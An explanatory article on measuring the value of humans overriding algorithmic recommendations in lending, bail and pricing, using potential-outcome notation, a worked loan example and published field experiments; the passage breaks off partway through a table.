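# Choosing the counterfactual comparison when valuing human overrides of algorithms

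## What is being compared when a human can override an algorithm?

Many organisations have an algorithm recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. In a bank, a scoring system recommends granting or refusing a loan, and a loan officer decides. In some courts, a risk-assessment tool recommends cash bail or release, and a judge decides. Doctors and child-protection workers use similar tools. A decision that goes against the recommendation is an override. Sometimes the algorithm cannot be left to decide alone. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of a risk score in a US child-protection agency and could not include a group of cases decided by the algorithm alone, because that was neither legal nor practical.

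People disagree about whether such arrangements do any good, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they compare the arrangement with different things. One analyst might compare it with the bank following every recommendation without an officer, while another compares it with the officer deciding without an algorithm. Both would say they are measuring the value of the same system, but their answers can differ in size and even in sign. Distinguishing these comparisons requires a little notation and no statistics beyond an average.

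### Recommendation, decision and override

A is the algorithm's recommendation in a case, and D is the final decision of the person who has seen it. In lending, 1 means granting the loan and 0 means refusing it. Many systems produce a score instead of a recommendation, so the organisation has to choose a cut-off. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the credit card manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which examines US banks, defines a cut-off score as the point below which the bank will not extend credit and at or above which it will. The chapter is still dated March 2007. Once the cut-off is set, every applicant has an A, whether or not anyone looks at it.

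An override is a case in which D differs from A. A restrictive override withholds what the algorithm would have granted, and a permissive override grants what it would have withheld. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same manual, calls refusing an applicant whom the system would approve a "high-side" override and approving one who misses the system's criteria a "low-side" override. It also sorts overrides by whether they rest on information that the score leaves out, a special rule that management has set for certain applications, or the officer's judgement alone. An officer who knows something that the model does not has an obvious way to outperform it. An officer relying on judgement alone might also outperform the model, but it is harder to explain why.

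H is the decision that the same person would make without seeing the recommendation. D and H differ whenever seeing the recommendation changes the person's mind. In a bank where every officer sees every recommendation, nobody observes H. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) separates the human's judgement, the AI's output and the final decision in much the same way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write D(1) and D(0) for the decisions called D and H here.

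### Potential outcomes and the value of a policy

A potential outcome, written Y(d), is what would happen in a case under decision d, whether or not anyone took that decision. Each loan applicant has two: Y(1), the result for the bank if it lends, and Y(0), the result if it refuses. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default loses it $4,000, then in thousands of dollars Y(1) is 1 for an applicant who would repay and −4 for one who would default, and Y(0) is 0 for everybody. The bank can observe only the outcome of the decision it takes. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) makes the same point about patients, whose outcomes are observed only under the treatment they received.

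Writing the outcome as Y(d), a function of the decision alone, implicitly assumes that a given decision leads to the same result whoever made it and whatever advice they had. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explicitly assume that the recommendation affects the patient or borrower only through the decision. This assumption can fail, as when a judge changes an arrestee's behavior by telling them what the tool recommended, an example given by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A loan officer who says "the computer turned you down, but I'm approving you" may similarly change how a borrower behaves.

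A policy is a complete rule for who or what decides every case. "Follow the score" is a policy, and so is "show the officer the score and do whatever the officer decides", even though nobody could write the officer's judgment as a formula. The value of a policy, written V, is the average result over all cases if that policy decided them. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (2026) defines it as the expected outcome of deploying the policy, and *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a lender's expected profit from a loan application.

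The average in that definition covers all cases, including applicants about whom the officer and the algorithm agree and applicants who never got a loan. It also depends on what the organisation has chosen to count. Here that is money, while Grimon and Mills counted, among other things, children's later hospital admissions for injury.

The last term, estimand, means the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) argues that researchers should define this quantity without reference to any statistical model, then work out which observable quantity would be informative about it and under which assumptions, and only then turn to the data. "The value of human oversight" becomes an estimand only once the alternative to oversight is specified, as in "how much more the bank would earn per applicant if the officer decided after seeing the score than if the score determined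 the decision." That quantity is the same whether or not the bank can estimate it.

### Three policies and three differences

Three policies matter most here. Ben-Michael and colleagues use all three, as do Grimon and Mills, though the names differ slightly. Under the algorithm-alone policy, the organisation carries out the recommendations automatically, and the policy's value, V(A), is the average of Y(A). Under the human-alone policy, people decide without the algorithm, and the value is V(H). Under the human-plus-algorithm policy, people decide after seeing the recommendation, and the value is V(D).

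*Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* points out that people usually want to know the difference between the values of two policies, rather than the value of either one alone. With three policies, there are three such differences, one for each pair.

| Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| V(D) − V(A) | What does human discretion add to the algorithm? |
| V(D) − V(H) | What does the algorithm add to the human? |
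| V(A) − V(H) | What would replacing the human with the algorithm do? |

The differences are linked. Subtract the first from the second and V(D) drops out, which leaves the third:

V(A) − V(H) = [V(D) − V(H)] − [V(D) − V(A)]

Any two of these differences determine the third, but we can infer very little about the others from one alone, and the usual kinds of evidence tend to supply at most one. Wang and Baiocchi observe that developers generally test a new algorithm on benchmark data, which shows how it performs by itself and not what happens when a person uses it. They also say that randomised trials of algorithmic assistance often implicitly aim to estimate the difference between assistance everywhere and assistance nowhere, which is V(D) − V(H). Neither kind of study is designed to estimate V(D) − V(A), the difference that bears on whether the person should keep the power to override the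 algorithm.

Other writers label the possible results rather than the differences. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "augmentation" when assistance improves human decisions (V(D) above V(H)) and "impairment" when it makes them worse. It uses "automation" when the AI should replace the human outright, and "complementarity" when the assisted human beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation does not imply complementarity, because an algorithm can improve a person's decisions and still make better ones without that person.

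### A lending example

The lender in the following example and all its numbers are invented, so we can know every outcome the calculations require, including what would have happened to loans the lender never made.

The algorithm would grant loans to 700 of 1,000 applicants. After seeing the recommendations, the officer refuses 60 of those 700 and grants loans to 40 of the other 300. That makes 100 overrides, 60 restrictive and 40 permissive. The officer and the algorithm agree on the remaining 900 applicants, 640 to be granted loans and 260 to be refused. A repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $4,000.

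| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Would default | Result, human-plus-algorithm | Result, algorithm-alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 640 | 576 | 64 | 320 | 320 |
| Algorithm grants, officer refuses | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | −40 |
| Algorithm refuses, officer grants | 40 | 34 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Both refuse | 260 | not needed | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 330 | 280 |

The 640 loans that both the officer and the algorithm would grant bring in 576 from repayments and lose 4 × 64 = 256 on defaults, which leaves 320 under either policy. If the algorithm decided alone, the lender would also make the 60 loans that the officer refuses, which would bring in 40 and lose 80, a net loss of 40. The 40 loans that the officer grants against the algorithm's advice bring in 34 and lose 24, a net gain of 10. The 260 applicants whom both refuse earn the lender nothing under either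 policy, however well they might have repaid.

The human-plus-algorithm total is therefore $330,000, and the algorithm-alone total is $280,000. With 1,000 applicants, these average $330 and $280 per applicant, so V(D) = 330 and V(A) = 280. The table does not show whom the officer would have approved without the algorithm, so the human-alone value has to be assumed. Suppose the same officer, deciding the same 1,000 applications unaided, would have earned an average of $310 per applicant.

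The three differences are now:

- V(D) − V(A) = 330 − 280 = +50. Human discretion adds 50 dollars per applicant.
- V(D) − V(H) = 330 − 310 = +20. The algorithm adds 20 dollars per applicant.
- V(A) − V(H) = 280 − 310 = −30. Replacing the officer with the algorithm would cost 30 dollars per applicant.

The algorithm helps this lender, because the officer earns more with it than without it. But it should not decide alone, at least as long as the officer's time costs less than 50 dollars per applicant. The first claim compares the assisted officer with the unaided officer, and the second compares the assisted officer with the algorithm alone. A manager who relies on the wrong comparison can lose money. One who learns that the algorithm alone does worse than an unaided officer, 280 against 310, might scrap it and lose 20 dollars per applicant. Another might see that the algorithm improves the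 officer's results, automate the whole process, and lose 50 dollars per applicant.

The officer's discretion pays here because both kinds of override increase the lender's profit. At these prices, a group of loans breaks even when 20 percent default, since four repayments cover one loss. Among the loans that both the officer and the algorithm would grant, 10 percent default. The loans the officer grants by overriding the algorithm default at 15 percent, which is still below the break-even rate. The 60 applicants the officer refused would have defaulted a third of the time, which is above that rate. Most of the gain (40 of the 50) comes from these refusals.

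### Why an override rate measures none of these differences

Overrides are easy to count. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, tells organisations to log when and why human reviewers override AI decisions. The FDIC lists three rates for lenders. In the example, the override rate is 10 percent (100 of 1,000 applicants), the high-side rate is about 8.6 percent (60 of the 700 above the cut-off), and the low-side rate is about 13.3 percent (40 of the 300 below it). The human agrees with the algorithm on the other 90 percent of applicants.

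If only 6 of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted, instead of 20, they would have been no riskier than the borrowers whom everybody approved. Those 60 loans would have earned 54 − 24 = 30. Algorithm-alone would rise from 280 to 350, while human-plus-algorithm would stay at 330 and human-alone at 310. Human discretion would then cost the lender 20 dollars per applicant instead of adding 50, and replacing the officer with the algorithm would gain 40 instead of losing 30. The override rates would stay the same, and so would the lender's accounts, because the applicants whose behaviour changed never received a loan.

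Agreement is no better a measure of what the algorithm adds, since a person may agree with a recommendation that had no influence on them. In a bail trial covering 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The tool also produced recommendations for the other cases, but the judge did not see them. Based on counts in the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9 percent when the judge could not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the judge seeing the recommendation. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 points but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

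Researchers who study reliance on AI know about this problem and have narrower measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the system's advice, but also a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. These measures are better for influence but still don't measure value, because an officer who gives way in 30 cases out of 100 gets the same score whether those were the best 30 to give way in or the worst. Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise object in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement does not show when people were right or how the advice influenced them.

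Counting how many overrides were correct takes outcomes into account, but it gives every mistake the same weight. In the original version of the lending example, the officer refused 60 applicants against the algorithm's advice, and 40 of them would have repaid. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that these refusals were a bad habit, since the officer was wrong about two out of three applicants. Yet the refusals saved the lender 40 thousand dollars overall, because each default avoided was worth four repayments forgone.

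Override rates can still be useful. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is really reviewing anything, and a sudden rise is worth looking into. But a high rate is not an achievement in itself, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns. It recommends that organisations combine such figures with qualitative reviews of cases. The FDIC has its examiners review the number and types of overrides and, as a separate task, determine what effect overrides have had on asset quality. The second task comes much closer to measuring a difference in value, but asset quality covers only loans on the books. An examiner of the invented lender could learn from it how the 40 permissive overrides turned out, but not the 60 refusals, where most of the gain was.

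## Is the right to override worth the same as the overrides people make?

The right to override can be worth the same as the overrides people make, but only under conditions that are easily violated. The officer at the hypothetical lender overrides the algorithm on 100 of 1,000 files, but has to read all 1,000 to find them. The right to override is the permission that makes those 100 overrides possible, and it also creates costs and side effects on the other 900 files.

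### The value of the overrides

V(D) − V(A) is the average of Y(D) − Y(A) over all cases. Where the officer agrees with the algorithm, D equals A, so the two outcomes are the same and the case adds nothing. The whole difference comes from the overridden cases. Adding up their gains and dividing by the total number of cases gives:

V(D) − V(A) = share of cases overridden × average gain per override

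In the lending example, the 100 overrides gain $50,000 in total, or $500 each on average. Since 10% of the 1,000 applicants are overridden, the gain per applicant is 0.10 × $500 = $50. Over the whole batch, that is $50 × 1,000 = $50,000, which matches the difference between the totals of $330,000 and $280,000.

As a statement about V(D) and V(A), this is just arithmetic. It becomes a substantive claim when someone uses it as the value of the right, meaning how much worse off the lender would be if it withdrew the officer's permission and let the algorithm run. For that to work, review has to cost nothing, cause no delay, and change nothing in the cases where the officer and the algorithm agree. The lender would also have to run exactly the same algorithm if nobody were reviewing it. Without these conditions, the calculation needs more terms:

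Value of the right = value of the overrides − cost of review − losses from delay + other effects on agreed cases − [V(A₀) − V(A)]

Here A₀ stands for the recommendations of whatever algorithm the lender would run if it knew that nobody would check them.

### Review costs money on every file

If reviewing a file costs $60, reviewing 1,000 files costs $60,000. The right to override is then worth $50,000 − $60,000 = −$10,000, even though the overrides are still worth $50,000. The lender spends $54,000 of the $60,000 on files where the officer changes nothing. It therefore spends $600 to find each override and gains $500 from it.

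A cost of $60 is plausible. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan, how much to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then meets online with the applicant and a customer officer for about 30 minutes before deciding. If the two officers together cost $120 an hour, each meeting costs $60. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions earned less on average than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, although they earned more in 52 percent of cases. The 0.5 percent doesn't include the cost of the meetings.

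A lender in this position could review only some of the files, but it's hard to know which ones to pick. If it could identify 400 files that account for 80 percent of the gain, review would bring in 40 and cost 24, so the right to override would be worth +16.

### Delay, and other effects where nobody overrides anything

An algorithm can approve a loan in seconds, while an officer may take two days. Suppose that 5 percent of the 640 applicants whom both would approve get tired of waiting and borrow elsewhere. Those 640 loans earn $500 each on average, so losing 32 of them costs $16,000. If the people who leave are the good risks, which is plausible since they have other offers, the loss is $1,000 each, or $32,000, which is most of the $50,000 that the overrides gain. These losses would not appear in a log of overrides, because the officer agreed with the algorithm about all of these applicants.

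Some overrides change when a decision is made. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who could overrule a system that recommended when to reorder stock and how much. They constantly postponed recommended orders and rushed to place orders when the system recommended none. An analyst who compares only the quantities ordered would miss these overrides, so the decision being compared has to include its timing.

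Human review can also help when the reviewer agrees with the algorithm. A loan officer may explain the repayment schedule when approving a loan, or a customer may take advice more seriously when a person endorses it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran an experiment with a large European savings bank that allows for such benefits. They compared investment advice from AI alone with advice from a human and an AI together, and asked whether the human's involvement benefited the customers who received it. A study that looked only at the advice the human had changed could not answer that question.

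### An algorithm designed with a reviewer in mind

A lender that expects an officer to catch bad loans may set a loose cut-off. Suppose that without an officer it would raise the cut-off and refuse 45 more applicants, of whom 31 would have repaid and 14 would have defaulted. Those 45 loans lose 56 − 31 = 25 thousand dollars, so dropping them raises the algorithm-alone total from 280 to 305. The right to override is then worth 330 − 305 = 25 thousand dollars, half of what the overrides appear to be worth, because the officer was partly making up for a loose cut-off that the lender set only because it had an officer.

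In general, if the organisation would retune the algorithm as well as it could before letting it run alone, V(A₀) cannot be lower than V(A), because the organisation could leave the algorithm unchanged. As far as retuning is concerned, the value of the overrides may therefore overstate the value of the right to override, but cannot understate it.

The overstatement can be large. Columbia Business School describes research on a company whose sales staff had discretion over centrally set list prices. Their discretion benefited the company, but centrally optimising prices for each market, using the same information as the list prices, could have raised profits by up to 27 percent over what the company earned with discretion. This figure is an estimate rather than a measured result, but it suggests that the sales staff were adding value to a pricing system that the company could have improved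 without them.

Retuning assumes that the algorithm would have the same data to learn from, which may be false. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and co-authors, points out that when managers override a recommended price, they change the demand figures that the algorithm later uses to update its recommendations. After a year of overrides, the algorithm differs from one that had been setting prices alone. It could be worse, or it could be better because its data include prices it would never have tried.

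Some organisations would not use the algorithm without a reviewer. For them, the alternative to keeping the right to override is the human-alone policy, so the relevant difference in the lending example is V(D) − V(H), which is 20 rather than 50. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found a modest effect of this kind in an online experiment. When participants had to delegate a decision fully, 66 percent preferred an algorithm's recommendation to an equally accurate human one. Letting them monitor and adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate.

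Wider adoption is a benefit only if the algorithm is worth adopting. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that assuming they can gives governments a false sense of security in adopting algorithms. If an agency adopts a bad algorithm because someone can override it, the resulting harm should count against the value of the right to override, even if every override improves on the algorithm's decision.

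### When reviewers stop looking

Reviewers' effort depends on how good they think the algorithm is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's advice without effort or make the effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of checking subtracts C. Suppose C is 0.2 and, for simplicity, the AI is equally reliable for every candidate. Checking then yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, following it yields 0.75, so the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, following it yields 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and makes mistakes on 15 percent of candidates. The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions, though this result depends on checking being infallible, which Dell'Acqua assumes to keep the mathematics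 simple.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was about 85 percent accurate, one that was about 75 percent accurate, a perfect one, or none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. Those with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, and their assessments were less accurate. The difference in the recruiters' accuracy was clear on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, but weaker when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI.

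This matters for anyone who estimates the gain per override under one version of a tool and then applies that estimate to the next. A better tool leaves fewer errors to catch, and it may also make reviewers less likely to catch the ones that remain. Reviewers' effort can rise or fall even when their right to override stays the same. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

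### Total, average and marginal value

The officer's overrides have a total value of $50,000 and an average value of $500. The lender can't tell from either figure whether the officer should have more discretion or less. That depends on the marginal value, which is the value of the overrides that would be added if the lender widened the right to override, or lost if the lender narrowed it.

Suppose the lender lets the officer refuse applicants on weaker grounds, and the officer refuses another 20, of whom 17 would have repaid and 3 would have defaulted. These refusals save $12,000 and forgo $17,000, a loss of $5,000, or $250 per refusal. The total value of the overrides falls from $50,000 to $45,000. The average over all 120 overrides is still $375, so a manager who looked only at the average would think the wider right was working well.

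*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out the marginal value of an override for a caseworker who has a fixed number of them. In each period, the caseworker sees how much an override would gain and decides whether to use one or save it. The paper defines the value of holding k overrides as the expected total result with those overrides minus the expected result of always following the default. The caseworker does best by overriding only when the gain is at least as large as the value of having one more override available later.

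Suppose there are two cases left, and in each the possible gain is 0 with probability one half, $200 with probability one quarter, or $1,000 with probability one quarter. The expected gain in a single case is $300, so a caseworker with one override should use it on the first case only if the gain is $1,000. Having one override is therefore worth 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 300 = $475. With two, the caseworker can take every gain, which is worth 2 × 300 = $600, only $125 more.

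In this model, allowing an extra override never does harm, because the caseworker sees the gain perfectly and so never overrides by mistake. Real reviewers make mistakes, so giving them more overrides can lower the total. Several companies have run experiments that bear on how often this happens.

### Experiments that block overrides

Some experiments replace people's decisions entirely with an algorithm's, so they do not measure the value of a right to override it. *Rise of the Machines* reports that algorithmic underwriting of car loans earned 10.2 percent higher profits than human underwriting. By contrast, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that when an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, timely completion fell by about 5 percentage points, from a base of about 40 percent.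 They note that an algorithm with managerial overrides might perform differently.

A better way to value overrides is to let people make them and then carry out only some. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, did this at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15 percent of stores and the merchants' decision in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but they increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that a growing product has little sales history for the tool to use, so the merchant's knowledge matters more.

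This experiment measures the value of the overrides merchants make, not the value of their right to override. Merchants still had to decide about the products, so the result excludes any time they would save without that right. The experiment does suggest that the retailer could keep the right for growth products and withdraw it elsewhere, which the 5.77 percent figure alone would not suggest.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can then lower the price further, but they apply the same discount in every country. The researchers used the algorithm's forecasts to predict how each intervention would change the profit margin compared with the algorithm's own price, then ranked the interventions by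 that predicted change.

The pilot covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days and included only interventions in the worse half of that ranking. Zalando blocked the managers' discounts in randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the managers. The main experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked every intervention in the treatment group, good or bad. The table shows the effects of blocking.

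| Sample | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: interventions predicted to do worst | −65.2% | −60.3% | +236.5% |
| Main experiment: all products | −5.5% | −3.7% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |
| Main experiment: products with a human discount | −39.4% | −38.1% | −12.7% (not significant) |
| Of these, worse half by prediction | −26.9% | −20.9% | +10.5% (not significant) |
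| Of these, better half by prediction | −49.6% | −51.2% | −32.1% |

The pilot's profit percentage is huge because it is measured against a small base. Without blocking, half of the pilot's products would have made a profit as a group and the other half a loss. The pilot's results also can't be generalized to all overrides, because the researchers deliberately picked the least promising ones. Someone who read only the pilot might abolish managers' discretion and lose the value shown in the bottom row of the table.

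The main experiment also gives a rough check on the identity. Human interventions accounted for about 15 percent of Zalando's revenue, so a 38.1 percent fall in revenue on those products should reduce total revenue by about 5.7 percent. The measured fall in total revenue was 3.7 percent, with a standard error of 2.4 points, which is compatible with that prediction.

The right to override and the overrides people make need not be worth exactly the same, because blocking overrides also affected products that no manager had touched. Prices rose by about 14 percent on the products with human discounts, yet the average price across all products fell slightly. Huelden and colleagues believe that the algorithm was balancing the overall price level in the treatment group. If so, withdrawing the right to override also changes the agreed cases, and only the all-products row includes that change.

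Both experiments mainly measure the value of the overrides themselves. Managers went on proposing discounts, and Zalando kept the limits that stop its algorithm from changing prices too suddenly. Huelden and colleagues think good interventions work partly because managers can go beyond those limits when they have reason to. Without category managers, Zalando might loosen the limits, and the experiments did not test an algorithm with looser limits.

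### Experiments that vary the right itself

To measure the value of the right to override, researchers have to assign it at random and compare everyone who has it, including those who never use it, with everyone who does not. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An algorithm decided how much of each product to restock. Some workers could not override it, some could override it freely, and some could make at most two downward overrides per machine.

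Compared with no overrides, unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95 percent but also cut sales by 1.19 percent. Whether the right to override freely is worth having therefore depends on how much the company saves by holding less stock. With a cap of two overrides, inventory fell by 1.28 percent and sales did not suffer. Removing the cap thus saved another 0.67 points of inventory but caused nearly all the lost sales. This difference is roughly the marginal value of the extra overrides, and it looks poor unless stock is very expensive to hold. However, it also partly reflects better choices under the cap, because workers with a cap chose better products to override. As at the car-parts retailer, growth-stage products were among those where discretion helped most.

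In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment that widened an existing right to override. The 428 lenders were suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit, and all of them used a credit-scoring company's model to decide how much credit to extend. They could already depart from its recommendations, within limits set by their employers. A randomly chosen half then got an on-screen slider for moving a customer's recommended credit line up or down, along with emails and a webinar explaining when to use it. This group's deviations from the model grew by 18 percent more than those of the other lenders.

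Over the next three months, the lenders with the slider saw greater improvements in their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores. The lower credit risk came only from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. Where lenders faced strong competition for a customer, the slider group took on worse credit risks but won more future sales, so whether the slider helped there depends on whether one counts defaults or business gained. Since both groups had some discretion throughout, the experiment measures the marginal value of widening the right to override and encouraging its use. It does not show what would happen if a lender abolished discretion, and Costello and colleagues say that they did not set out to compare humans with machines.

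Such experiments also have to last long enough for people to start using the right. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority over prices. The managers began using it only after two months. In a six-week trial, there would have been no price changes to record, and the right would have appeared to be worth about zero. That estimate would have been correct for those six weeks but a poor guide to the following year.

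## Which outcomes does the algorithm-alone comparison need, and which are missing?

Few organisations experiment with their own overrides. Most have only a log of past cases that records the algorithm's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome. The log contains nearly everything an analyst needs to compare human-plus-algorithm with algorithm-alone, except for some outcomes in the disagreement cases, where the decision differs from the recommendation. Those few missing outcomes can leave even the sign of V(D) − V(A) unknown.

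### Why agreed cases cancel

Suppose the lender in the example lost its repayment records for the 640 loans that the officer and the algorithm would both grant. Let G be whatever those loans earned, and let R be the result on the 260 applicants whom both would refuse. The human-plus-algorithm total is G + R plus the result of the officer's decisions in the other 100 cases. The algorithm-alone total is G + R plus the result of the algorithm's recommendations in the same 100 cases. Subtracting one from the other gives:

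Difference = (G − G) + (R − R) + (officer's result in 100 cases − algorithm's result in the same 100 cases)

The first two brackets are zero whatever G and R are, which leaves only the 100 disagreement cases.

The 10 percent default rate on the 640 agreed loans is probably the most reliable figure the lender has, but it has no bearing on V(D) − V(A). The lender could lose the records of those loans and still make the comparison.

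The lender does know which 100 cases matter. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that an analyst can rerun an algorithm on old applications, which nobody can do with an officer.

### What is missing after each kind of override

For each case where the human and the algorithm disagree, the comparison needs both Y(D), the outcome of the human's decision, and Y(A), the outcome of the algorithm's. The organisation carried out D, so the log can contain Y(D) but not Y(A). This is a problem unless someone can work out Y(A) without observing it.

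| Applicants | Needed for V(D) − V(A)? | Result of officer's decision | Result of algorithm's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grant (640) | No | Recorded | The same |
| Officer grants, algorithm refuses (40) | Yes | Recorded | Known to be 0 |
| Officer refuses, algorithm grants (60) | Yes | Known to be 0 | Missing |
| Both refuse (260) | No | Known to be 0 | The same |

After a permissive override, the lender sees whether the borrower repays and knows that refusing the loan would have earned nothing, so it can calculate the gain or loss from its own accounts. After a restrictive override, the lender needs to know what the loan would have earned, but it cannot observe this because it never made the loan.

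D'Amour ran into this asymmetry as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. The company could use repayment data to check whether borrowers the model would have refused had defaulted, because the loan officers had lent to them. It had no such data on applicants the officers had refused but the model would have approved.

A lender whose officers could only make permissive overrides would not have this problem. In the example, the 40 permissive overrides earned $10,000, so V(D) − V(A) would be $10,000, and the lender could calculate it from its log. The more applicants officers refuse against the algorithm's advice, the less the lender can learn from its log about whether those refusals were right.

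Bail works the same way if refusing release means jail. When a judge releases someone the tool would have held, the court learns whether that person comes back for the hearing. It also knows that the person could not have missed the hearing had the tool's decision stood, because they would have been in jail. But if the judge holds someone the tool would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back.

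In Dane County, though, an arrestee given cash bail may pay it and go free, so the result of a cash-bail recommendation isn't known in advance. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how well each policy sorts arrestees by what they would do if released without having to pay. They have that outcome for permissive overrides but not for restrictive ones. In the 948 cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge made 162 permissive overrides and 70 restrictive ones, so the outcome is missing in fewer than a third of the disagreements.

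The "known" result of a refusal also depends on whose results count. A lender that refuses a good applicant loses a profit it never sees, but the applicant may lose much more. D’Amour similarly argues that bad loans mainly hurt the lender, which can observe them, while mistaken refusals, which nobody observes, mainly hurt applicants. If the lender also counted applicants' losses, Y(0) would no longer be 0 for everybody.

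### How far the missing outcomes could move the answer

A real lender would not know that 20 of the 60 applicants refused by the officer would have defaulted. Let q be that unknown number. The other 60 − q would have repaid, so lending to all 60 would have earned, in thousands of dollars:

(60 − q) − 4q = 60 − 5q

Refusing them was therefore worth 5q − 60. The permissive overrides earned 10, which the lender does know. Together:

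Value of the overrides = 5q − 60 + 10 = 5q − 50

With 1,000 applicants, the same number is also the value in dollars per applicant.

| Would-be defaulters among the 60 (q) | Default rate | Value of the overrides, thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −50 |
| 6 | 10% | −20 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 0 |
| 20 (the true number) | 33.3% | +50 |
| 60 | 100% | +250 |

Since q can be anything from 0 to 60, the value of the overrides has bounds of −50 and +250. This range includes zero, so the lender can't tell from the log alone whether the officer's discretion makes or loses money.

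The bounds are 300 apart because each of the 60 unknown applicants could have repaid, worth 1, or defaulted, worth −4, a difference of 5. Per applicant, that is $5,000 × 6 percent = $300. D'Amour shows that, in general, when a comparison is based on a single group of human decisions, the width is proportional to the share of cases that the human refused and the algorithm would have accepted. Permissive overrides do not add to the width. A larger log would not narrow the bounds per applicant, which would still be −$50 and +$250 if the lender had 100,000 applicants and its officers behaved in the same way.

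The calculation does replace a vague question with a precise one. The lender no longer has to ask whether its officers have good judgement in general, only whether at least 10 of these 60 applicants, or one in six, would have defaulted. Its credit managers may well have an opinion about that. (The refusals taken alone break even at q = 12, but the profit on the permissive overrides covers a small loss.)

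### Borrowing the default rate of approved loans

Estimating q from the loans that the lender made can give the value of the overrides the wrong sign. The algorithm would have granted 700 loans. The lender made 640 of them, and 10 percent of those defaulted. Applying that rate to the other 60 gives q = 6 and values the overrides at 5 × 6 − 50 = −20. A lender that withdrew the officer's right to override on this basis would expect to gain $20 per applicant but would lose $50. Using the 15 percent default rate of the permissive overrides instead gives q = 9 and a value of −5, which still has the wrong sign.

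The borrowed rate can be wrong because the officer did not choose the 60 at random. Of the 700 applicants whom the algorithm would accept, 84 would default, or 12 percent. If the officer refused 60 of them at random, the refusals would include 7.2 future defaulters on average. The default rate among the rest would also average 12 percent, so the borrowed rate would be right. But an officer who can spot bad risks refuses more of the future defaulters, which lowers the default rate among the approved loans and makes the borrowed rate too low for the refused applicants. The next table holds the permissive overrides fixed and changes only how well the officer picks the 60 refusals.

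| How the officer picks the 60 refusals | Would-be defaulters refused | Default rate on the other 640 | Estimated value, using that rate | True value |
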